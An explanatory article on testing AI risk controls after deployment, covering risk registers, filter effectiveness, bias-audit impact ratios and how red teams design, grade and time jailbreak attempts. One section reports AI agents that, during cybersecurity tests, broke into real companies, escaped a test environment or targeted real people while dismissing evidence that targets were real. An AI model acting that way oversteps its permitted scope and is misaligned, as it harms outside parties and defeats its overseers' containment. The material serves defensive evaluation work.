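# Red teaming and bias audits as tests of AI risk controls after deployment

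## Controls, residual risk and the risk register

Red teaming and bias audits are two ways of testing an AI system that people already use. In red teaming, people or software make a structured attempt to get the system to fail in a specified harmful way, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. A bias audit measures how a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people, such as how often a recruitment tool recommends women compared with men. One reason organisations run these tests is to check a claim they have already written down that a measure they took against a risk is working.

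That claim is usually recorded in a risk register, a list that an organisation maintains of its risks, with a rating, controls, an owner and a planned action for each. A control is any measure meant to make a risk less likely or less harmful, such as a filter on a chatbot or a recruiter's review of applications that a machine rejected. Controls meant to stop people from misusing an AI system are called safeguards. Registers and controls are much older than AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing and computer security.

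### What a register entry contains

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a typical risk register template. Each row lists an identifying number, a priority, a description and category of the risk, estimates of likelihood and impact, an exposure rating that combines the two, the chosen response and its cost, an owner, and a status. The owner is accountable for the risk, though someone else may manage the response day to day.

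The description is an important part of a risk register entry because testers can use it to decide what to attempt. NIST asks for a scenario that includes a cause, a weakness, the thing affected and the resulting harm. In its own example, a construction crew cuts an unprotected cable and takes a company's financial systems offline. An entry that reads "A member of the public obtains working instructions for a poison from our chatbot" describes an outcome a tester can try to bring about, whereas "Chatbot misuse" only names a topic.

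Exposure is usually likelihood multiplied by impact. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, gives that formula and also allows colour scales such as red, amber and green. Numerical scores are rough, and a risk scored 10 is not measurably twice as bad as one scored 5, but organisations use the scores to rank risks and decide which ones get money and attention.

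Most registers rate both inherent risk, which is the risk as it would be without the control, and residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the control in place. Management then compares the residual risk with its tolerance, the amount of remaining risk it is willing to bear. Inherent risk is partly hypothetical, because a working organisation has nearly always done something about the risk already, so the NIST guide uses the term "current risk". NIST's *Manage*, another chapter of the AI playbook, defines residual risk more broadly as the sum of all unmitigated risks, including those the organisation accepted or transferred to someone else. A test of a control concerns the narrower quantity, what remains of one risk after one control is applied.

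A small error about how well a control works can cause a large error in the residual risk. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot for dangerous help, and the company believes that its filter stops 95% of them. It would expect 50 to get through. If the filter really stops 90%, 100 get through, which is double the residual risk the company expected. Nobody reading the register would notice, because whoever filled it in based the residual rating on the same mistaken belief. Registers therefore tend to be least reliable about the risks that an organisation thinks it has dealt with. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns operators to expect a higher level of risk to remain in AI systems even after they apply controls.

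### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would reduce the risk if it worked as specified. Operating effectiveness is whether it works as specified in daily use over a period.

The distinction between a control's design and its operation is sharpest in financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for examining a company's controls over its financial reporting. Under its standard *AS 2201*, the auditor tests design by asking whether the control can prevent or detect errors and fraud large enough to matter if competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. Interviews, observation and document review are ordinarily enough, often in a walkthrough that follows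 one transaction from its start to the company's books. To test operation, the auditor asks whether the control is running as designed and whether the person who performs it has the competence and authority to do so. The auditor uses the same methods and may also perform the control again to see whether the result agrees.

The standard also ranks these methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give, from weakest to strongest: asking people (inquiry), observation, inspecting documents, and re-performance. Inquiry is never enough on its own. A developer's assurance that the filter works is evidence from inquiry, while sending a forbidden request to the live filter is much closer to re-performance.

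Outside auditors who report on service companies make the same distinction with two types of report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) explains that a Type 1 report examines the design of controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report covers their design and operation over a period, typically six to twelve months. A Type 2 auditor might sample the employees who left during that period and, in an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, confirm that the company revoked each one's access, which the auditor could not learn from the company's policy on departing employees.

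NIST's glossary entry for *security control assessment* covers whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". AI makes it important to check the outcome separately. With a lock or an approval form, the outcome follows fairly directly from correct operation. A filter trained on examples can run without a fault and still let through a request it should block, because the wording is unlike anything in its training examples. Its specification describes what the developers wanted, but assessors can't use it to determine how the filter will treat a new sentence.

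Testing an AI control before launch can give decent evidence about its design, but it cannot establish operating effectiveness, which is whether the control works over a period of use. A laboratory trial in January cannot show that an update in March left a filter intact, that engineers kept it switched on in June, or that real users phrase their requests as the testers did. NIST's Manage chapter uses the word "drift" for changes in a system's performance and trustworthiness once it is in operation. Under the PCAOB's standard, testing a control over a longer period provides more evidence than testing it over a shorter one.

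A learned filter that worked at launch may not keep working, because its inputs change, some people look for ways to get past it, and the supplier may replace the underlying model. The same standard generally treats an automated control as lower in risk than one that depends on an individual, provided that the surrounding IT controls are sound. Software does apply checks more consistently than people do, but this is a much weaker reason to rely on a learned filter than on a rule such as "reject any invoice without an order number", which applies the same check to the same kind of input every day. The UK code recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

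A failure in a control's design can look identical from outside to a failure in its operation. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a handwritten request for dangerous help and gets an answer. If the filter's specification covered only typed text, the design failed and the company needs a different filter. If the specification covered images but a software release disconnected that part, the filter failed in operation. That repair may take an afternoon, though the company should also find out why no one noticed the fault.

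### Where the two tests come from, and what each suits

Red teaming began as a military exercise. During the Cold War, American planners had some of their own people play the Soviet side, the red team, to test plans against an opponent trying to defeat them. Computer security had taken up the practice by the early 1970s, when "tiger teams" were trying to break into the US armed forces' own computers, and hired attackers have since become a normal part of security work. AI developers borrowed the term for attempts to make a model behave harmfully, and the attacker may now also be a model.

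Bias audits come from employment law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination in hiring, and in 1971 the Supreme Court applied it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* to a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The court held that the Act covers practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation, which lawyers call disparate impact. After *Griggs*, a comparison of the rates at which an employer selected different groups could itself be evidence. Modern bias audits still make that comparison, usually by dividing one group's selection rate by another's.

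These origins largely explain what each method is good for. Red teaming looks for failures that an adversary could cause. Such failures may be almost absent from ordinary traffic, since most chatbot users never ask for anything dangerous, and an average over a million conversations would hide them. Yet one success by a determined attacker can matter more than all the other conversations. A bias audit measures a pattern across many ordinary decisions and needs no adversary. A single rejection can't reveal the pattern, because that applicant may have been rejected for a good reason.

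Red teaming and bias audits are poor substitutes for each other. Logs of a chatbot's everyday use provide little evidence of how its filter would stand up to a skilled attacker. A red team that feeds a recruitment tool a few dozen crafted CVs might learn that changing the name changes the score, but would not learn how real applicants fared last year. An audit of twelve months of decisions covers the whole period, as a Type 2 report does, whereas a red team tests the system only as it stood on the days of the attack.

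Some controls, such as human review of a machine's decisions, need both red teaming and a bias audit. A reviewer might approve a cleverly worded fraud, and a red team could discover this. The reviewer might also overrule the machine more often for one group than for another, which only an audit of the records would show. The UK code requires those who rely on human oversight as a risk control to verify the technical measures behind it.

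### What NIST asks for after deployment

The main AI-specific guidance in the US is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page, the framework is voluntary and is being revised. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST will revise the accompanying playbook once the framework is finished, and it is unclear how the playbook's passages on measuring bias will read.

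The playbook already asks for most of what a risk register holds. The Manage chapter asks organisations to rank their risks, choose whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and document the residual risk for the system's buyers and users. It also calls for regular monitoring after deployment to detect and respond to drift. The Govern chapter adds an inventory of AI systems and periodic review, and lets each organisation choose "an appropriate interval" for checking whether a system is still accurate and unbiased.

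NIST's older *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, which covers information systems in general, is more specific about what should follow a test. After an assessment of controls, it calls for a report, repairs to the deficient controls, updated security and privacy plans, and a dated plan of action.

Under NIST's 2025 guide, organisations merge the risk registers of single systems into registers for the whole enterprise, which senior executives use to decide where money goes. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 7 December 2026, extends the scheme to technology risk in general. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence", the heading under which the agency now files its AI work, among the fields covered. A board can therefore receive a reassuring risk rating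 that rests on an untested assumption about one filter.

### Two entries before any test

The two entries below belong to an imaginary company. It scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and tolerates a residual score of up to 10.

| Field | Entry A: public chatbot | Entry B: applicant screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A user obtains dangerous help, such as instructions for a poison, and someone comes to harm | The tool recommends qualified applicants from some groups less often than others, and they lose the chance of a job |
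| Inherent risk | Likelihood 5 × impact 5 = 25 | Likelihood 4 × impact 4 = 16 |
| Control | A filter blocks requests for dangerous help | A bias correction in training removes unfair differences between groups |
| Residual risk | Likelihood 2 × impact 5 = 10 | Likelihood 1 × impact 4 = 4 |
| Basis for the residual rating | The developer's description of the filter | The developer's note on the training method |
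| Owner | Head of customer products | Head of recruitment |
| Planned action | Review in twelve months | None |
| Status | Control in place, no test since launch | Control in place, no test since launch |

The filter in Entry A is a safeguard because it exists to stop misuse. It lowers the likelihood of harm but not the impact, because a poison recipe that gets through is as dangerous as it would be without the filter. The entry's score is also exactly at the company's limit. If the true likelihood is 3 instead of 2, the score rises to 15 and the risk is higher than the company's own rules allow.

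Entry B has no planned action because its residual risk looks acceptable. The developer trained the tool on past hiring decisions and corrected for their slant by giving extra weight to successful applicants from groups that earlier recruiters had seldom hired. NIST's Govern chapter notes that debiasing techniques that rely on demographic information can be in tension with the legal ban on intentional discrimination, so the company's lawyers may want to add a separate row for that risk. The correction also isn't guaranteed to work for later applicants, who may differ from those in the old records.

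In both entries, the entire reduction from inherent to residual risk (25 to 10 and 16 to 4) depends on a claim in the control row that the company got from the developer. Nobody has yet attacked the filter or counted whom the screening tool recommends to test these claims.

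## Turning a control into a claim that a test can refute

Both entries in the imaginary company's register have the status "control in place". This status would still be true if the filter let every dangerous request through, or if the bias correction didn't change whom the tool recommends. Before anyone can test a control, the company has to replace the status with a claim that a test could show to be false.

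### What a testable claim specifies

A testable claim names the harm, the people it concerns, the version of the system, the metric, the threshold and the period. If one of these is missing, people can argue afterwards about what the result means. Entry A doesn't define "dangerous help", for example, so each tester has to decide whether a list of poisonous garden plants counts. The claim should specify the people because a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a chemist, and a recruitment tool can treat men and women alike while disadvantaging older applicants. The version should cover the model, the filter and their settings, since a supplier can change any of them.

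The metric is what the testers measure. For a red team it is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. The threshold is the worst value at which the company will still call the claim true, and the period is the range of dates the claim covers.

*Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to state what the definition leaves out. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, is about automated tests of what models can do, but the advice applies equally well to red teaming.

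Setting the threshold in advance matters most. A company that learns that 4% of attacks succeed before it has set a threshold can easily persuade itself that 5% was always acceptable. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, calls for tests of high-risk AI systems "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A probabilistic threshold allows some failures but limits how often they may happen.

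The company can take its threshold for Entry A from the register, once it decides what its likelihood scores mean. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means an attack success rate of up to 2%, and a likelihood of 3 means a rate above 2% and up to 10%. A test result of 4% would then contradict the rating in the register and put the risk above the company's limit.

### AISI's five steps

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out a five-step process. It is written for developers of the most advanced models, but a company that merely runs a chatbot can follow the same steps if its supplier answers some questions.

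The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. AISI suggests starting from existing policies. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The requirement should also name the people the developer is worried about and state any assumptions. For Entry A, an assumption might be that attackers have an ordinary account and not a stolen staff password.

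In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards, which AISI sorts into three kinds. System safeguards, such as Entry A's filter, stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as banning an account, keep that person out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working. A developer that lists only its filter may discover that nobody is responsible for updating it.

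The third step is to gather and document evidence. The evidence can come from red teaming, from testing the safeguards on existing sets of harmful requests, or from software that searches for weaknesses. AISI wants outsiders either to collect some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has collected. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

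The developer judges whether the safeguards are sufficient only after making the plan, because the developer has to justify both that the safeguards meet the requirements now and that they will continue to meet them. AISI recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

Taken literally, a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" an attack allows no successful attempts, and hardly any filter could meet it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) addresses this problem by discussing which metrics to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. The accompanying paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its central claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected amount of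 large-scale harm stays below a stated threshold.

Red-team results alone are not enough to estimate the amount of harm. AISI's approach feeds them into a model along with estimates of what the AI can do and how real attackers behave. The imaginary company's scale is much cruder because it converts an attack success rate directly into a likelihood score. Most of the chatbot's real users who want a poison recipe are less skilled than the red team and give up sooner, so a 2% success rate among red-team attempts does not mean that 2% of those users will get one.

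### Comparing the system with the control switched off

A failure rate measured with the control on reflects only the residual risk. To find out how much the control reduces risk, testers also need the failure rate with the control off.

Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts to get instructions for a poison from the chatbot without its filter, and 200 succeed, a failure rate of 40%. The other 300 fail because the model itself refuses or gives a useless answer. With the filter on, 10 of 500 attempts succeed, or 2%. The filter's effectiveness is the proportion of failures it prevents:

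Effectiveness = 1 − (failure rate with the control / failure rate without it)

= 1 − (0.02 / 0.40) = 0.95, or 95%

Vaccine trials use the same formula, with infections in place of failures.

Another company's chatbot might also fail in 2% of attempts with its filter on, but in only 2.5% with the filter off. Its filter's effectiveness is 1 − (0.02 / 0.025), or 20%. Both companies can truthfully report a 2% failure rate, but the second company's model refuses nearly all the attempts without the filter's help. If the company's register attributes the low failure rate to the filter, an update that makes the model more compliant could raise the risk sharply without any change to the listed control.

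Weak attempts can also produce a low failure rate. If the red team's requests almost never succeed with the filter off, they reveal little about the filter. If none succeed, the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

Effectiveness alone is not enough either. A filter that is 95% effective leaves a failure rate of 2% if the rate without it is 40%, but 4% if that rate is 80%. The company therefore needs one threshold for the failure rate, which helps determine the residual risk, and another for effectiveness, which determines how much credit the control deserves.

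The comparison is fair only if the filter is the sole difference between the two conditions. The model version should be the same, and the testers should have equal skill and time. Sending identical wording in both conditions makes the filter look more effective than it is, because a real attacker will rephrase a blocked request. Red teams therefore also record how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard. The company also needs enough attempts to make luck an unlikely explanation for the difference in results.

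For Entry B, "off" means a second version of the screening tool that the developer trains on the same hiring records without the extra weights. The company can run both versions on the same applications. If the control is a human reviewer, the company can compare the machine's recommendations with the final decisions, as long as it records both.

A filter that blocks every request would stop all the dangerous ones but make the chatbot useless, so a test also has to measure the control's side effects. For Entry A, the main side effect is blocking legitimate requests, such as a parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the chatbot receives 200,000 legitimate requests a month, wrongly blocking 1% of them means 2,000 refusals, twice the number of people in the earlier example who asked for dangerous help.

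The extra weights in Entry B's correction may make the tool less accurate at recognising people who can do the job. The company has to decide which kind of accuracy it cares about. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that one business may mainly want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to screen out unqualified ones.

### Testing the live system or a copy

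Switching off the filter on the public chatbot would create the risk the filter is meant to reduce, so testers should run the unfiltered half of the comparison on a copy. A copy also lets them make thousands of attempts without slowing the service for customers. But it may lack things that affect a real attack, such as account bans and staff who respond to alerts, and its settings may differ from the live system's. If a software release has disconnected part of the live filter, a test on a copy that still runs the old software will miss the fault.

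Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), selected banks and other financial firms undergo red-team tests on the live systems that run their critical functions. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Normally, only a small "control team" inside the firm knows about the test, because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. According to the regulation, these tests can crash systems or expose data, which is one reason they are restricted to firms where they are justified.

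A company with an ordinary chatbot can run the full comparison on a copy and then make fewer attempts on the live system with the filter on. If the live system fails more often than the copy, the company should find out what differs before it relies on either failure rate. It can also send requests that the live filter blocked to an isolated copy without the filter, to see how many would have produced a dangerous answer.

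Entry B is easier to test safely. Auditors can read last year's decisions and run the uncorrected version on old applications without affecting anyone. Sending invented applications to the live tool is riskier, because one of them could take an interview place from a real applicant.

### When a test does harm

A test on a copy can still affect the outside world. In 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had entered real companies' systems or acted against real people during cybersecurity tests. The models were working on their own, often for hours, on exercises that required them to break into a simulated target. To measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off safeguards, as in the control-off half of the comparison above.

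The AI developer Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July, after it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm whose test environment it used, knew this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

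Meta confirmed a similar intrusion by its Muse Spark model on 5 August and also attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Gold (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May, according to a press report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). OpenAI's agent, by contrast, escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

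AISI also had an incident, in an exercise that deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents acted outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and that their targets included real people, but it found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) puts the rate in its own tests at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two figures come from different exercises with different access rules, so neither is a general rate for AI agents. Even the lower rate matters, because Irregular says that testing a model before release typically takes thousands of simulations.

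In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned with a bias, tending to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Either explanation gives testers a reason not to rely on a model's good behaviour to contain a test.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...*, quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who criticised the companies for not watching the tests in real time. Anthropic and AISI have both since adopted real-time monitoring. Their changes, together with Irregular's, suggest some rules of engagement, the conditions that everyone involved accepts before a test begins:

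- Cut the test system off from the internet unless someone can justify a connection, and check the isolation before every run. Irregular also wants to recheck the names of fictional targets, because one of its invented companies shared a name with a real website.
- Tell the testers, including any AI agents, which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a statement such as "You do not have internet access", which can turn out to be false.
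- Confirm that the exercise has a solution within its scope. Some of the agents looked for targets elsewhere when they could not reach the intended one.
- Monitor the test while it runs, using a monitor that has the scope and can stop the exercise and alert a person.
- Agree on the set-up in writing with any outside testing firm, and decide in advance whom to notify if something goes wrong. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

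A chatbot that only returns text cannot break into another company's systems. The main hazard in Entry A's test is the text, since the 200 successful attempts in the worked example would leave the company with 200 sets of instructions for a poison. The company should limit who can read them and delete them after scoring. The company will need the whole list if it later lets the chatbot send emails or run code.

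### Testing one control or the whole set

After the incidents, Anthropic checked which of its controls would have stopped the three cases it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and a filter for its autonomous coding tools would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Testing all the controls together could easily have hidden that weakness, since the released model's filters would have stopped every attack.

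Testing controls only one at a time doesn't show whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of requests get past both. If both fail on the same wording, 10% do. Each filter's individual results are the same in both cases, so the company has to test the filters together to find out which case applies. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows some components, such as account bans, to be tested separately because testing everything at once is often impractical. It then combines the results, using assumptions about how the components overlap.

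Article 9 of the AI Act requires the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, to be acceptable. The imaginary company should therefore measure Entry A's failure rate with every control running. To find out how much the filter contributes, it should switch off only the filter, leave the model's refusals and the account bans in place, and measure the rate again. The difference between the two rates is what the filter adds to the other controls, which may be much less than it would achieve by itself.

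### The claims for entries A and B

The company can now replace "control in place" in Entry A with this claim:

> In every monthly test from January to June 2027, red-team members with an ordinary account and no training in chemistry get working instructions for making a poison in at most 2% of attempts against version 3 of the chatbot with version 5 of the filter. The filter lowers the attack success rate by at least 95% compared with the same chatbot without it and blocks at most 1% of legitimate requests.

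This claim is narrower than the original entry, which covered all dangerous help. Other kinds of help, such as instructions for a bomb, need separate claims, and so do attackers who are trained chemists. Because the claim covers every monthly test, a 6% success rate in March would count against it even if the six-month average were below 2%.

For Entry B, the metric is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The company sets the threshold at 0.8, following the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact:

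> Among applications from 2026 that met the job's written minimum requirements, version 2 of the screening tool recommended every sex and ethnic group at a rate at least 0.8 times that of the most recommended group. Adding the bias correction to the tool at least halves its shortfall from equal rates and lowers the share of strong candidates it recommends by at most 2 percentage points.

The effectiveness formula works here if the impact ratio's shortfall from equality replaces the failure rate. Suppose that without the correction the tool recommends 30% of qualified men and 18% of qualified women. The impact ratio for women is 0.6, so the shortfall is 0.4. If the corrected tool recommends 30% and 27%, the ratio is 0.9 and the shortfall is 0.1. The correction removes 1 − (0.1 / 0.4), or 75%, of the shortfall.

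To measure any accuracy lost through the correction, the company could ask experienced recruiters to rate a random sample of the applications without seeing the tool's recommendations, though the recruiters may have biases too. The company also needs the uncorrected version from the developer for comparison. Without it, the company can still test whether the tool's recommendations meet the 0.8 threshold, but it cannot tell whether the correction produced the result.

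## How a red team tests a live safeguard

The claim for Entry A limits how often testers may succeed, but the company decides which requests they try, who they are, how much they are paid and how their answers are scored. A poor decision on any of these can make a weak filter look strong. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a complete test for an imaginary developer, and Anthropic has published the results of several real tests.

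### Writing the requests

A red team starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and how they would go about it. Entry A's threat model describes a customer with an ordinary account and no training in chemistry who wants to poison someone. Experts then write the requests that such a person would need the chatbot to answer. The example safety case recommends covering every stage of the attack, with requests divided among the stages roughly as a real attacker's would be. It also withholds the requests from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the filter to the test.

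The choice of requests can greatly change the result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month exercise in which outsiders attacked a prototype of Anthropic's filters, using ten requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only 4 of the testers' reports contained a substantial answer to the hardest request, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. A company could therefore improve its results just by choosing harder requests. Sharma and colleagues recommend using requests that real attackers would need answered.

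Some real requests are too dangerous to give to testers. The company can use milder stand-ins if it can show that the filter blocks them as thoroughly as the real requests. If the filter blocks the stand-ins more thoroughly, the test will understate the risk.

### Choosing and paying the testers

The testers should be at least as good at getting past safeguards as the expected attackers, and at least as well resourced. In the example safety case, the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. The testers may use whatever that person could, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and any public description of the safeguards. If they still fail, a similar attacker would probably fail too, whereas a weaker team's failure would be little evidence of that.

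Skill at jailbreaking is different from knowledge of the subject. Entry A's claim excludes trained chemists because a chemist could fill the gaps in a poor answer, or supply part of the recipe and ask for the rest. One participant supplied parts of an answer in a public test that Anthropic ran in February 2025. Partly for that reason, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an article with the same title as the paper by Sharma and colleagues, classes the participant's jailbreak as borderline.

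Testers on a flat wage have little reason to keep trying after an unproductive week. The example safety case gives contractors a wage plus a bonus that grows with what they extract, and pays members of the public only when they succeed. It drops contractors who fall far behind the others and advises against using testers who own shares in the developer, since they would gain if the safeguard tested well.

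The payment rules also affect how far testers pursue an attack. Sharma and colleagues describe an exercise in which an answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. They acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

### Access and logs

Entry A's testers work from ordinary accounts, as the claim requires. They may rephrase a request, split it up or make the requests in any order. A real attacker has to follow the order of the project, so letting testers start with the easy requests makes the test harder on the filter than a real attack would be.

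The company should log every request and answer, with the time, the tester, the versions of the model and filter, and the filter's decision. The times let the company estimate how many hours testers worked. Sharma and colleagues divided their logs into periods of fixed length, counted the periods in which each tester was active, and calibrated the total against hours that testers reported in a survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so even complete logs give only a rough measure of effort.

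Logs can also show whether a failure came from the filter or from the software around it. In one report from the same exercise, the filter had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after each flag. The report therefore seemed to show that the safeguards had failed on every request, although the fault was in the control's operation and not its design.

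### Grading the answers

An answer that gets past the filter may still be vague or wrong. The example safety case therefore grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is no help and 1 is as helpful as an answer from an unprotected model trained to comply with every request. Entry A's company would need its supplier to provide these comparison answers, because its own copy of the chatbot still refuses many requests even with the filter off.

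Comparing a model's jailbroken answers with its normal ones matters because a jailbreak can make the answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks of a kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier filters. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Counting only unblocked answers would have made both attacks look like complete successes.

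Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade answers against a checklist of facts taken from the unprotected model's answers. The results depended heavily on the pass mark. When an answer needed half the unprotected model's detail to pass, 9 of 113 reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten requests. When it needed all of the detail, no report had more than five. Many answers scored highly because of weaknesses in the checklist and were much less useful than their scores suggested, so someone with the right expertise should read at least the highest-scoring ones.

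An AI grader may also refuse to score some submissions. In Anthropic's public test, the grader refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader with corrections.

Testers who see their scores have an advantage over real attackers, who may have to follow instructions to find out that they are wrong. The example safety case allows this advantage but limits testers to one submission every five minutes, which stops them from reaching a high score by repeated guessing.

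### Measuring effort

The result for each tester is a curve that shows how many requests the tester has fulfilled after a given number of hours. Suppose the imaginary company gives two testers the same 20 requests and 60 hours each:

| Hours needed to fulfil | Tester 1 | Tester 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 12 | 4 |
| 5 requests | 13 | 30 |
| 10 requests | 15 | Not reached |

Tester 1 spent 12 hours finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests in a subject, and then moved through the set of requests quickly. Tester 2 found an easy request early but had to start almost from scratch on each of the others.

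A pass-or-fail test would give the filter the same result against both testers because it doesn't measure how long the filter lasted. In a 2024 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, testers broke the weakest models within minutes, while the best-protected ones took many hours, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Testers broke nearly all the models within about a day, so a pass-or-fail score would have hidden the difference. Delay is valuable in itself because some attackers give up and the company has more time to notice the others.

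A low success rate can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers sent 695,000 queries to an earlier version of the filters and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, about one per 53,000 queries. That rate is far below Entry A's limit of 2% of attempts. But four of the 13 were jailbreaks that obtained reasonably detailed answers to every request in the test, and an attacker who has one of these no longer needs to search. The company should therefore add a minimum effort to its claim, for example that no tester gets a first working answer in under 20 hours.

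The type of harm determines which part of the curve matters most. The example safety case concerns large-scale harm that takes an attacker weeks of work and many answers. For that kind of harm, Tester 1's result is more worrying. According to the safety case, its argument is harder to make when a few answers are enough. One poison recipe may be enough, so Tester 2's four hours is the most worrying number in the table for Entry A.

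Effort is still an imperfect measure. A novice might need 100 hours to do what an expert does in 12, and once someone posts a working method online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. The red team in the example safety case therefore keeps working after release and searches social media and black markets for methods others have found. The developer then combines the testers' curves, extends them beyond the hours tested, and uses them to estimate the risk.

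### Testing account bans separately

If the live system bans testers after three suspicious requests, they spend their time opening new accounts and the company learns little about the filter. In the example safety case, the main test therefore runs without bans. The system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds the delay that a ban would have caused. Their pay still depends on avoiding bans, so, like real attackers, they have a reason to be discreet.

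A second team measures the cost of a ban by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity. The calculation is then simple:

Total effort = hours spent getting past the other safeguards + (number of bans × hours needed to replace an account)

Suppose Tester 1 would have received six bans before the tenth request, and opening a new account takes five hours. The total effort rises from 15 hours to 15 + (6 × 5) = 45 hours. If the company asks new customers only for an email address and opening an account takes two minutes, the bans add 12 minutes. The effort a ban adds therefore depends on the company's identity checks. The company needs to run this second test only once for a given set of checks.

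The test must also account for daily updates to the safeguards. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests fulfilled in an afternoon, before the next update, while a real attacker who can use only a few answers a day would face an updated filter the next morning. In the example safety case, the safeguards are therefore updated every 24 hours or after a set number of fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

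### Reporting the results

The report to Entry A's owner should include the curves, the success rate, the versions tested and all the hours testers spent, including those that produced nothing. It should also list what the testers were not allowed to do, but leave out the dangerous answers. When the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested other companies' models in July 2026, it shared the unredacted transcripts only with the affected developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

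Owners also need to know how bad each successful attack is. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the AI industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond what their existing tools offer, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

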